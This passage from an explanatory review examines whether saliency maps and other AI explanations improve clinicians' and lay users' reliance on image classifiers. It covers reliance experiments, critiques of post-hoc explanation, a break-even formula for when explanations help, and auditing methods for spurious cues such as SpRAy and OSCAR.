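Accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than people with maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. Text made people more likely to agree with the AI overall. They accepted 67.3% of its suggestions with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

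Maps also reduced accuracy, by 4.9 points compared with no explanation, when their quality didn't match the quality of the output (a good map for a wrong answer, or a poor map for a right one). When the two did match, maps and text together improved accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 4.5 points over maps alone, so maps alone were only about 1.8 points better than no explanation in these cases.

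A doctor at work can't tell which cell of the table a case belongs to without knowing whether the AI is right. But wrong suggestions usually came with poorer explanations, so the maps contained some information about the quality of the AI's output, though not enough to improve the participants' overall accuracy.

The participants' preferences did not match how useful the explanations were. On average, they ranked text first, even though it led them to accept the most mistakes, and maps last, slightly behind no explanation at all. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier produced all the suggestions.

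Maps also took time. People needed 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a map and 43.1 with a map and text.

### What a map adds to the output

Many experiments compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who see both an AI's answer and an explanation of it, so they can't show what the explanation added.

Jin and colleagues separated the effect of the AI's output from the effect of the saliency map in an experiment that Ud Din and colleagues rate among the most reliable. They asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours called gliomas on 25 MRI scans, in three successive conditions. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's output, and 88.5% with the output and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. If every neurosurgeon read every scan, it amounts to about 7 more right answers out of 875.

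Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the maps, 31% got worse. Most changes were therefore right, but accuracy hardly moved, so the maps can't have changed many decisions. The order of the conditions also favoured the maps, because the neurosurgeons had already worked on the task twice before they saw the first one.

More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed support in diagnosing breast cancer, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location, and then to more detailed maps with confidence scores. They concluded that more explanation does not always improve trust or performance. Ud Din and colleagues, summarising the results, reported that as the detail increased, the clinicians became less accurate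 than they had been with the AI's output alone and found the system harder to understand. They also reported that the clinicians' trust did not change significantly.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each person estimated 65 images alone, then with a model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation consisted of heatmaps and example images, since the model works by comparing parts of the new image with parts of images from its training. (It is therefore not a purely post-hoc explanation, and the model estimates a number instead of choosing a class.)

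| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The explanation's effect of 1.4 days was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues compared the stages with a test meant for two separate groups, although the same ten people took part in both. That makes a small but consistent improvement harder to detect, but here some clinicians did better with explanations and others did worse.

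The clinicians also varied in how they used the model. One agreed with it on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. Always adopting the model's estimate would have given an average error of 9.4 days, so the explanations helped the first clinician, if only by making them defer more. The researchers admit that the clinicians had not trained for this task, though it is related to their work.

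To measure reliance, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 150 days, sees that the model estimates 170, and settles on 163, the weight given to the model's estimate is 13/20 = 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 before sonographers saw explanations, and 0.71 with them, which is not a significant change.

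Reported trust didn't change significantly either, though agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. However, the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly but significantly, as it did for the people who solved Cohen and colleagues' puzzles.

Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit. But clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those whose errors had shrunk (the correlation was −0.74). With ten people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a hospital could ask its staff whether the maps help them and let each person switch them off. However, it conflicts with Kayser and colleagues' finding that people preferred the explanations that misled them.

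In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians judged pictures of skin lesions first alone, then with an AI's diagnoses, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations named the signs of melanoma that the AI had found and outlined them on the picture. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, as the neurosurgeons and the six breast radiologists did, so the increase in trust and confidence reported in the title could also come from having had more time to get used to the system. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by showing maps to some people and not to others at the same stage.

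### Good ratings and small gains

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven of the studies used attribution methods, most commonly Grad-CAM. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly, and how many of those reported a positive effect of any kind of explanation.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive |
|---|---|---|
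| Usefulness in the clinic | 22 | 20 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

Clinicians generally seem to like explanations. In the largest survey of Grad-CAM maps in the review, 97 clinicians rated them highly for trust and ease of understanding. But these ratings don't measure whether the maps improved diagnosis, and clinicians can like a map without understanding it. In another study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood AI outputs.

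Not all clinicians like saliency maps. Ten radiologists rated several attribution methods for prostate scans poorly on every measure, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. CheXlocalize similarly found poor localisation on chest X-rays.

Many of the 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions are probably not good evidence that explanations make clinicians more accurate. Ud Din and colleagues accept comparisons with clinicians who had no AI at all, so their count mixes the benefit of explanations with the benefit of AI. One of their two examples of a positive result is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the AI's output. Elsewhere in the review, they cite the same experiment as evidence that maps add nothing significant.

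The quality of the studies is a further reason for doubt. Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and 33 of the 51 involved ten clinicians or fewer. In the better studies of heatmaps, they find that the maps improve clinicians' opinions of an AI system but rarely improve their diagnoses. In a crossover experiment with 16 participants, for instance, orthopaedists were no more accurate when they saw coloured saliency maps in addition to the AI's output.

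Only six studies directly tested what happens when the AI is wrong. The two with good results used special designs, such as giving the arguments for and against a diagnosis, rather than ordinary heatmaps. In one of the others, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, whatever type of explanation they saw.

The review says that the field lacks randomised controlled trials, but it omits Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, which assigned maps at random and had more than half as many participants as all 51 studies combined. Including it would strengthen the review's conclusion about accuracy but weaken the suggestion that heatmaps make overreliance worse, since the biased model reduced accuracy slightly less among clinicians with maps than among those without them.

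Nearly all this evidence comes from people who knew that no patient depended on their answer. One exception is an emergency department trial in which 45 physicians received an AI's outputs with Grad-CAM maps while examining real patients for COVID-19 pneumonia. They did not change their diagnoses. The trial reveals little about maps in particular, because the outputs had no effect either. But it suggests that clinicians at work may pay less attention to AI than volunteers who have agreed to test it. Another trial, at three centres, found that diagnoses improved when an AI with explanations helped clinicians grade narrowed neck arteries.

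### Experts and lay people

If maps help people who know enough to check an output but not enough to do without it, non-specialist doctors should benefit most. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, supports this. AI advice made non-radiologists more accurate at reading X-rays. Radiologists improved only slightly, and not significantly, but they became more confident. Marking the area on which the AI based its prediction also improved physicians' accuracy.

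The title of Gaube and colleagues' paper refers to "correct explainable AI advice", and the word "correct" matters because anything that makes people accept correct advice more often will improve their accuracy. The non-radiologists' gain therefore shows that marks on an X-ray can reduce underreliance. To test whether less expert doctors are also easier to mislead, researchers have to include wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did with their hospital clinicians.

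Years of experience are a poor guide to who will use AI well. Pesapane and colleagues found that the least experienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead, but Rezaeian and colleagues found that clinicians' performance and their trust, as measured by their behaviour, did not depend on age or experience. Nicolson and colleagues also cite an experiment without explanations, by Yu and colleagues, in which experience did not clearly predict which clinicians would benefit from AI. How well a person can judge the particular image may matter more. The sonographers had spent years looking at fetuses, but their estimates of gestational age from a picture were still off by more than three weeks.

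Lay people usually can't check a medical image, but an explanation may still help them if it gives them two images to compare. In an experiment by Mertes and colleagues, 118 people saw LIME maps, relevance propagation maps or counterfactual images, which are X-rays altered so that the AI's output would change. People shown counterfactual images reported more trust and satisfaction, and understood the AI better, than people shown either kind of heatmap.

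Ud Din and colleagues call Mertes and colleagues' study the most rigorous in their review, and it is their strongest evidence that clinicians do better with examples than with heatmaps. But the study's participants were not medical experts. A radiologist already knows what the X-ray would look like without the disease, and may learn much less from seeing that image.

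## Is a partial explanation worse than knowing that a system is opaque?

In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about ten points, whether or not they saw its saliency maps. Some critics of post-hoc explanation would expect people to make worse decisions with maps than without them. They worry that someone who sees part of how a classifier works will think they understand it, while someone who knows it is a black box will stay on guard.

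This claim is partly about what explanations leave out and partly about how people behave with and without them. The critics have argued the first part in much more detail.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of a black box must be wrong. If an explanation matched the black box's calculation exactly, it would be the same model, and people could use it instead of the black box. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that people can't trust the explanations or the black box.

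An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reason for them. COMPAS is a commercial system that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

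Rudin objects that saliency maps leave out too much. She shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Researchers usually show only the map for the correct class, so readers miss the problem and gain unwarranted confidence in both the map and the classifier.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to simplified copies of a model, such as ProPublica's, and a saliency map isn't meant to reproduce the classifier. "Covering the watermark lowers the score by 0.4" can be a true statement about a classifier even though it leaves out nearly everything else. An explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time can also be useful if it looks odd mainly when the classifier fails.

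For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would replace the black box with an interpretable model. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models led her team to correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

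Both examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks have a large advantage on images, though she thinks engineers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. She mainly compares an explained black box with an interpretable model. A hospital that already has a black box and is deciding whether to turn on heatmaps needs to compare that black box with and without them.

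Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that explanations have drawbacks even compared with leaving a black box unexplained. A post-hoc rationale need not be the actual reason for the output, so it gives people the false impression that they understand the model better ("ersatz understanding"). People then fit the explanation into a story that suits what they already believed, and become overconfident.

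Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that a post-hoc rationale can hinder the investigation after an accident. If regulators approved only models that are easy to explain, they might exclude the most accurate ones for tasks such as image recognition.

Babic and colleagues would rather treat medical AI like a drug. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they can reasonably rely on it because they know the regulator has approved it and other experts have scrutinised it. The US Food and Drug Administration, however, has cleared most AI devices through a route that requires them to be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without clinical trials. Babic and colleagues want more trials, at least for some higher-risk devices, and less emphasis on explanations.

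They make exceptions. If an AI system helps allocate scarce dialysis machines, fairness may require an interpretable model even if it is less accurate. Researchers can also use explanations to generate hypotheses to test. But the paper's evidence that explanations mislead consists of general weaknesses of human reasoning. It cites no experiment that compares people using a black box with explanations to people using one without them.

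Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also argue that tested performance is a better basis for trust in medicine. They think current methods of explaining decisions about individual patients are unlikely to win health workers' trust, make the AI's decisions transparent and reduce bias, as people hope explanations will. They recommend thorough validation on diverse populations instead.

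Ghassemi still sees some use for explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of one of her talks, recommends using them to audit AI systems for flaws and biases. This is consistent with her argument about patients, because an auditor can look at thousands of maps and test whatever looks suspicious, while a doctor treating a patient has only that patient's map.

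Afroogh and colleagues build on Rudin's logical argument to claim that either a post-hoc explanation of a black box is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. The second possibility seems more serious, because people could make allowances for an explanation whose error rate they knew. Afroogh and colleagues add that people can rely on a system without understanding the model, because it performs consistently and they can verify its outputs. They accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

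### The argument in military AI

Military users face a similar choice between understanding a system and testing it. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) examines the predictability of military AI (whether a system does what people expect) and its understandability (whether it does so for intelligible reasons). An operator with long experience of a system may be able to predict what it will do without knowing how it works.

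Holland Michel therefore asks how much of each property a given use requires, and how militaries could ensure that a system meets that requirement. His proposals include standard metrics for both properties, and research into whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of a system and prepare them for unpredictable behaviour. A heatmap alone would not give an operator the experience gained in training or the results of testing.

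In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), the West Point professor Scott Sullivan argues that testing a targeting system isn't enough. The law of war requires commanders to verify that a target is military and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. He argues that a commander can hardly do this without knowing what information led the system to recommend the target and how the system weighed it. Greater accuracy doesn't remove the difficulty, because the law requires a human judgement about the particular attack.

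If Sullivan is right, commanders need the real basis of the recommendation. A plausible but unfaithful heatmap wouldn't provide it, and might lead a commander to think they had it. His argument therefore supports only explanations shown to be faithful, not heatmaps in general.

### Why free information should not hurt

There is a general reason to doubt that a partial explanation could be worse than none. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about the value of information. Suppose someone must choose an action, knows how likely each signal is in each possible situation, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. An extra signal that costs nothing can never lower that person's expected result, whatever the decision is about. They can always ignore the signal, so they will act on it only when this improves their prospects. If a is the action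 and s is the signal,

E[maxₐ E(payoff of a | s)] ≥ maxₐ E(payoff of a)

On the left, the person sees the signal before choosing, and on the right they choose without it.

By Blackwell's full theorem, one source of information is at least as good as another for every such decision-maker exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise or discarding detail. Removing a saliency map leaves only the classifier's output, so the output with the map is at least as good for a perfectly rational user.

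The theorem also holds for unfaithful maps, as long as the user knows how often they mislead. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images, and a user who decides alone is right 70% of the time. A user who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones should accept them all, which gives 80 correct decisions. Now add maps that look odd for 8 of the 80 right outputs and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. An output with an odd map is right only half the time, so the user should decide those 16 cases alone. That gets 11.2 of them right on average instead of 8, and raises the total to 83.2. If the maps looked odd for the same share of right and wrong outputs, a rational user would ignore them and still get 80.

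Partial transparency can therefore do harm only where one of the theorem's assumptions fails, most obviously when people misread the explanation. MIT Technology Review describes an experiment in which people used interpretability tools on a model trained on US census data, in tasks typical of data scientists' routine work. The tools sometimes helped them find missing values, but people tended to misread the charts and trust them too much, and some couldn't describe what the charts showed. People also became more eager to deploy the models, even when they felt something was wrong.

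Reading an explanation also takes time and attention that the user could have spent on the image. Similarly, a regulator might accept an explanation in place of a clinical trial and so lose the better evidence. This seems the most convincing part of Babic and colleagues' case, because it applies even if the explanation is true.

Finally, a developer may choose which maps the user sees, publishing those that highlight the animal and leaving out those that highlight the grass. A rational user who knew how the developer chose would discount the maps, so the selection harms people who mistake it for a fair sample. In Rudin's husky and flute example, the map for "husky" looks like good evidence until the reader sees the map for "flute".

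### The break-even condition

Whether an explanation improves decisions depends on how it changes the acceptance of right and of wrong outputs. Let p be the classifier's accuracy and q the probability that the person is right when they override it and decide alone. The person accepts a share r of the right outputs and a share w of the wrong ones. The share of correct decisions is then

p × [r + (1 − r)q] + (1 − p) × (1 − w)q

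When the classifier is right, the person is correct if they accept its output, and correct with probability q if they don't. When it is wrong, they can be correct only by overriding it. If an explanation changes the acceptance rates by Δr and Δw, everything else cancels and leaves

change in correct decisions = p(1 − q)Δr − (1 − p)qΔw

If both rates rise, the explanation helps only if

Δr/Δw > (1 − p)q / [p(1 − q)]

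In the invented cases A, B and C from the beginning, p was 0.8 and q was 0.7, so the right-hand side is 0.14/0.24, or about 0.58. Acceptance of right outputs therefore has to rise by at least 58% as much as acceptance of wrong ones. Compared with case A, which had no explanation, the always plausible map in case B raised acceptance of right outputs by 15 points and of wrong ones by 40. That ratio is 0.375, which is below the threshold. The map in case C raised acceptance of right outputs and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so it had to help.

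If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong outputs by the same amount d, the formula reduces to (p − q)d, which is positive only if the classifier is more accurate than the person. The same reassuring map could therefore improve a novice's decisions and worsen an expert's. For an expert with q = 0.9 and the same classifier, acceptance of right outputs would have to rise at least 2.25 times as much as acceptance of wrong ones to avoid making decisions worse.

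The formula assumes that q is the same whether the classifier is right or wrong, but an image that fools a classifier may well be hard for people too. Suppose the person is right on 80% of the images that the classifier gets right but only 30% of those it gets wrong, so that their overall accuracy is still 70%. Then q is 0.8 in the first term and 0.3 in the second.

| Compared with case A | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Change per 100 decisions, q = 0.7 throughout | Change per 100 decisions, q = 0.8 and 0.3 |
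|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | +15 points | +40 points | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Case C | +10 points | −30 points | +6.6 | +3.4 |

The harm in case B disappears, because most of the wrong outputs that people now accept are for images they would have got wrong anyway. The benefit in case C halves for the same reason. So to find out how harmful a misleading map is, an experimenter has to measure how well people do alone on the images that the classifier gets wrong.

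Counting correct decisions also treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose a mistake on an image the classifier gets wrong costs k times as much as a mistake on one it gets right. The second term is then multiplied by k:

p(1 − q)Δr − k(1 − p)qΔw

In a milder version of case B, acceptance rises by 15 points for right outputs and 20 points for wrong ones, with q at 0.7 throughout. If all mistakes are equally serious, the map adds 0.8 correct decisions per 100. That gain disappears when k is about 1.3. If k is 2, as it might be when the classifier's mistakes are mostly missed tumours and the person's are mostly unnecessary scans, the map does as much harm as the map in case B did when all mistakes counted equally. Case C is better than no explanation for any value of k.

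### A transparent model and a flat with three bathrooms

An experiment on house prices gives some of the best evidence that showing people more of a model can make them worse at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people, in four preregistered experiments, to estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. Everyone received the same predictions for the same flats. Some people saw the model as a black box, while others saw exactly how it calculated each price. In the simplest version, the calculation was

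price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Most of the flats were ordinary, but the researchers also included some on which the model would fail. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula gives $1,516,000 for it, but only $816,000 for the same flat with one bathroom. Anyone who notices that the flat is odd should estimate a price well below the model's.

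People who saw the formula were better at anticipating the model's predictions. On ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people with the black box did. On the flat with three bathrooms, they stayed closer to the model's inflated price in three of the four experiments.

| Experiment | People | Design | Did people who saw the formula correct the model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
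| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates first | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people failed to notice the unusual flat because they were overloaded with information and busy with the formula. The results of the last two experiments fit this explanation, because looking at each flat before seeing the model, or reading a message that the flat was unusual, would draw people's attention back to the flat. In the first two experiments, people also performed worst with the fullest display, which showed how the model weighed eight features.

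The formula was complete and true, so a gap between the explanation and the model, which critics blame for misleading people, can't account for this result. The formula is the kind of interpretable model that Rudin recommends, though she recommends it for high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and the experiment tested neither. The researchers used the large weight on bathrooms to work out which flats the model would overprice. Seeing the formula helped them look for failures, but it seems to have distracted people who only wanted a price.

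The black box didn't make people careful either. In the first two experiments, which included a group with no model, people with a model made larger errors than people without one on a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. This comparison pools everyone who had a model, but it fits the results for the biased X-ray model, which also misled clinicians who saw only its outputs.

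The experiments used a single linear model and asked lay people recruited online to estimate a price, not to judge a class. They show that extra information can hurt in practice even when it is accurate, but not that a heatmap has this effect.

### Telling people about a model's limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment more closely related to saliency maps. In it, 418 people in the UK judged an AI's outputs for 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with scores for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma and how reliable the output was, along with an Integrated Gradients map. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each output and how accurate they thought it was, and those who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

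The five groups differed only in their introduction to the system:

- no example outputs
- examples of confident outputs
- examples of unconfident outputs
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can change the output and the map a lot, although the lesion is the same

The last group trusted the outputs most, although it should have trusted them least if awareness of a model's limits made people cautious. Its average trust was about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 in the group without examples. The gap was still about 0.06 after the researchers adjusted for people's general tendency to trust AI and other differences.

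This doesn't mean that admitting a weakness raises trust, because the two groups also differed in whether they saw examples. The fairer comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration, where the difference was only about 0.02 and not significant. The demonstration may have had no effect on trust, but there is no sign that it made people warier.

The higher trust was not necessarily a mistake, either. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's performance. On three of the six, the gap between trust and performance differed significantly between the group that saw the demonstration and the group without examples. The set of 15 cases that people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in this gap on average, while the introductions added about 3%. People showed no sign of becoming better calibrated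 over the 15 cases.

Everyone in this experiment saw the saliency maps, and nobody had to accept or override an output. The experiment therefore measures how disclosure affects trust in a system with explanations, but it doesn't show whether people would have made better decisions without the maps.

### Does awareness of opacity make people careful?

Testing the critics' claim requires comparing people who see a partial explanation with people who know that the system is opaque. Few studies include a group that is told this, and most use a group that simply gets no explanation. Someone who sees only "pneumonia: 85%" may never wonder how the model arrived at it, or may assume that its developers know. The earlier experiments found that people in such groups often follow wrong outputs, but this doesn't show what they would do if they were told that nobody can say why the system gave its output.

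It also isn't clear how a person should respond to learning that a system is opaque. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that human experts are opaque too. When scientists classify images, irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously, and they can't fully describe their own thinking. People can still have good reasons to trust their classifications. If so, opacity alone is no reason to reject a classifier's output, and people need to know how well the classifier has performed.

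The break-even formula shows why general wariness isn't enough. Suppose a warning lowers people's acceptance of right and wrong outputs alike by 10 percentage points. The number of correct decisions per 100 then changes by −(p − q) × 10. If the classifier is right 80% of the time (p) and the person 70% (q), that is one fewer correct decision per 100. In this situation, knowing that the system is opaque improves decisions only if it leads people to check the outputs and so reject a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones.

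In an experiment already described, Adebayo and colleagues warned people about possible spurious cues. Those who saw only the outputs gave the flawed classifier a higher median rating than the sound one, while those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave the sound one the higher median rating. This hints that a partial explanation is better than a warning alone, but the warning was about spurious cues, not opacity, and the groups were small enough that a one-point difference between medians could easily be due to chance.

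## Which uses of explanations make reliance more accurate?

Saliency maps seem better suited to auditing a classifier, as Ghassemi recommends, than to judging a single output. For single decisions, it is more promising to change what people see along with the output, or when they see it.

### Sorting thousands of maps

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that looking at individual saliency maps can't establish that a model consistently avoids spurious cues. Studying every map would take too long.

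The researchers who found the watermark behind "horse" proposed a way around this. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few typical ones:

1. Choose a class and compute a layer-wise relevance propagation map for every image of interest.
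2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of maps is, and group the maps that resemble each other (spectral clustering).
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to find out how many well-separated groups there are.
5. Look at the maps in each group and decide whether they show a sensible way to recognise the class.

To illustrate step 4 in the simplest version of spectral clustering, suppose there are four maps in two pairs. Maps in the same pair have a similarity of 0.9, and maps from different pairs have a similarity of 0.01. We build a matrix with each map's total similarity to the other three (0.92) on the diagonal and the negative of the similarity between each two maps elsewhere. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.04, 1.82 and 1.82. Each well-separated group contributes one eigenvalue close to zero, so the jump after the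 second eigenvalue means there are two groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes. One classifier used Fisher vectors instead of a deep network. SpRAy sorted its "horse" maps into four groups, which highlighted the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a watermark on upright photographs, and a watermark on wide ones.

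The other classifier was a deep network that only accepted square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and SpRAy found a group of "aeroplane" maps that highlighted it. The researchers had missed this earlier when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

They then tested both suspicions by changing the images. Changing the padding of the aeroplane photographs strongly affected the network's output. Cutting the watermark out of horse photographs made the Fisher vector classifier much less likely to output "horse" but hardly changed the deep network's output. Adding the watermark to a photograph of a Ferrari switched the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

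### Why an audit can use unreliable maps

In an audit like this, the maps only have to suggest cues the classifier might be using, because tests on altered images then show whether it uses them. If eight out of ten suggestions are wrong, the developer has wasted eight tests but still found two faults, whereas a doctor given the same misleading maps may reject eight correct diagnoses.

Combining many maps also averages out errors that vary from map to map, but not errors that all the maps share. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without one, so a thousand maps would have been as misleading as one. The test is therefore still necessary when many maps are combined.

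Missed cues are a more serious problem than false alarms. If no group of maps looks suspicious, the developer has nothing to test, but the classifier may still rely on a cue that the maps don't show or that nobody recognises. An audit that finds no faults therefore doesn't prove that there are none.

One weakness of SpRAy is that it groups saliency maps by where they are bright rather than by what the image shows there, as Hinns and Martens (2025) note in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. A watermark whose position varies between images would probably produce several groups, which may be why the horse watermark appeared as two groups, one for each photograph format.

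Their alternative, Segment Attribution Tables, uses a second model to find named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The score for each part is its average attribution per pixel, ignoring the sign:

score of a part = |sum of the attributions of its pixels / number of its pixels|

Averaging these scores over many images gives a table of what matters most, wherever it appears.

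Hinns and Martens tested this with networks trained to tell horses from zebras. They put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra training photographs and varied how many they marked. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebras had one, while accuracy barely reflected it. Even with 25% of the training zebras marked, adding watermarks to the test zebras changed accuracy by only 3.6 points.

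That comparison somewhat overstates how useful the tables are. Only zebras had watermarks in the test, so a watermark never indicated the wrong animal. Clark and colleagues saw a larger drop when some of the watermarks were on the wrong class, and a test like that might have exposed the problem earlier. Hinns and Martens also told the second model to look for watermarks. That model can choose parts for itself, but this experiment doesn't show that the tables would have revealed a cue nobody had thought of.

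Experts can't see some cues even when they look for them. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say how. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, look for such cues with a method called OSCAR, which compares three networks. The first is the network being audited, such as one that detects Alzheimer's disease. The second is trained on the same task, with data in which the disease is equally common in men and women, and the third is trained to recognise the patient's sex.

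OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their typical attribution in each network. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex classifier's more closely than the balanced network's ranking does, the audited network may be using sex as a shortcut. Achara and colleagues report that their measures rose and fell with the strength of the link between sex and the label in the training data. They call this correlational evidence, so it also needs a follow-up test. The auditor also has to name the attribute in advance and have labels for it.

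False alarms are also common in audits that don't use saliency maps. A popular method is the linear probe, a simple model that tries to recognise a concept from the numbers inside one layer of the network. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) audited a skin cancer classifier with pictures in which a microscope lens often appeared alongside melanoma. The lens never appeared in the classifier's training pictures, so the classifier couldn't have learned to rely on it. But a probe can use a layer's information about melanoma to guess which pictures have the lens, and it gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance.

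Their own method, ICON, calculates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. As more of the melanoma pictures used to train each successive classifier contained lenses, the share ICON attributed to the lens in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%. ICON also reports how much of the variation none of the listed concepts explains. A large unexplained share could mean that the auditor has missed a cue, but it doesn't identify the cue, and it could also come from a legitimate sign of the disease.

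These experiments measured what the audits detected, not whether anyone's reliance became more accurate. Any improvement in reliance depends on what the developer does next, such as retraining the classifier, withdrawing it, or warning users about the images it fails on.

### Would more faithful maps help?

A user with a single map can't check whether it is faithful, but better maps might solve this problem. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people's understanding of an AI improves as its explanations become more correct.

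Their 200 participants looked at wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A short stretch of each curve decided its class, with a peak meaning class A and a valley meaning class B. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the right stretch was hard to find without help. A heatmap highlighted this stretch, but for three of the four groups the researchers had shifted the heatmap to cover only part of it. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's output for 20 more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

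| Overlap of heatmap and deciding stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Making the heatmaps more correct helped, but not steadily. Raising correctness from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the experiment was too small to tell whether 100% is better than 85%. A researcher who improves a method's faithfulness score by a few points can't assume that users will notice.

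Even perfect heatmaps weren't enough for most people. With full overlap, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, while many of the others stayed close to chance. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that the shape of the curve there decided the class. (Some people described only the highlighted areas and never mentioned the curve at all.)

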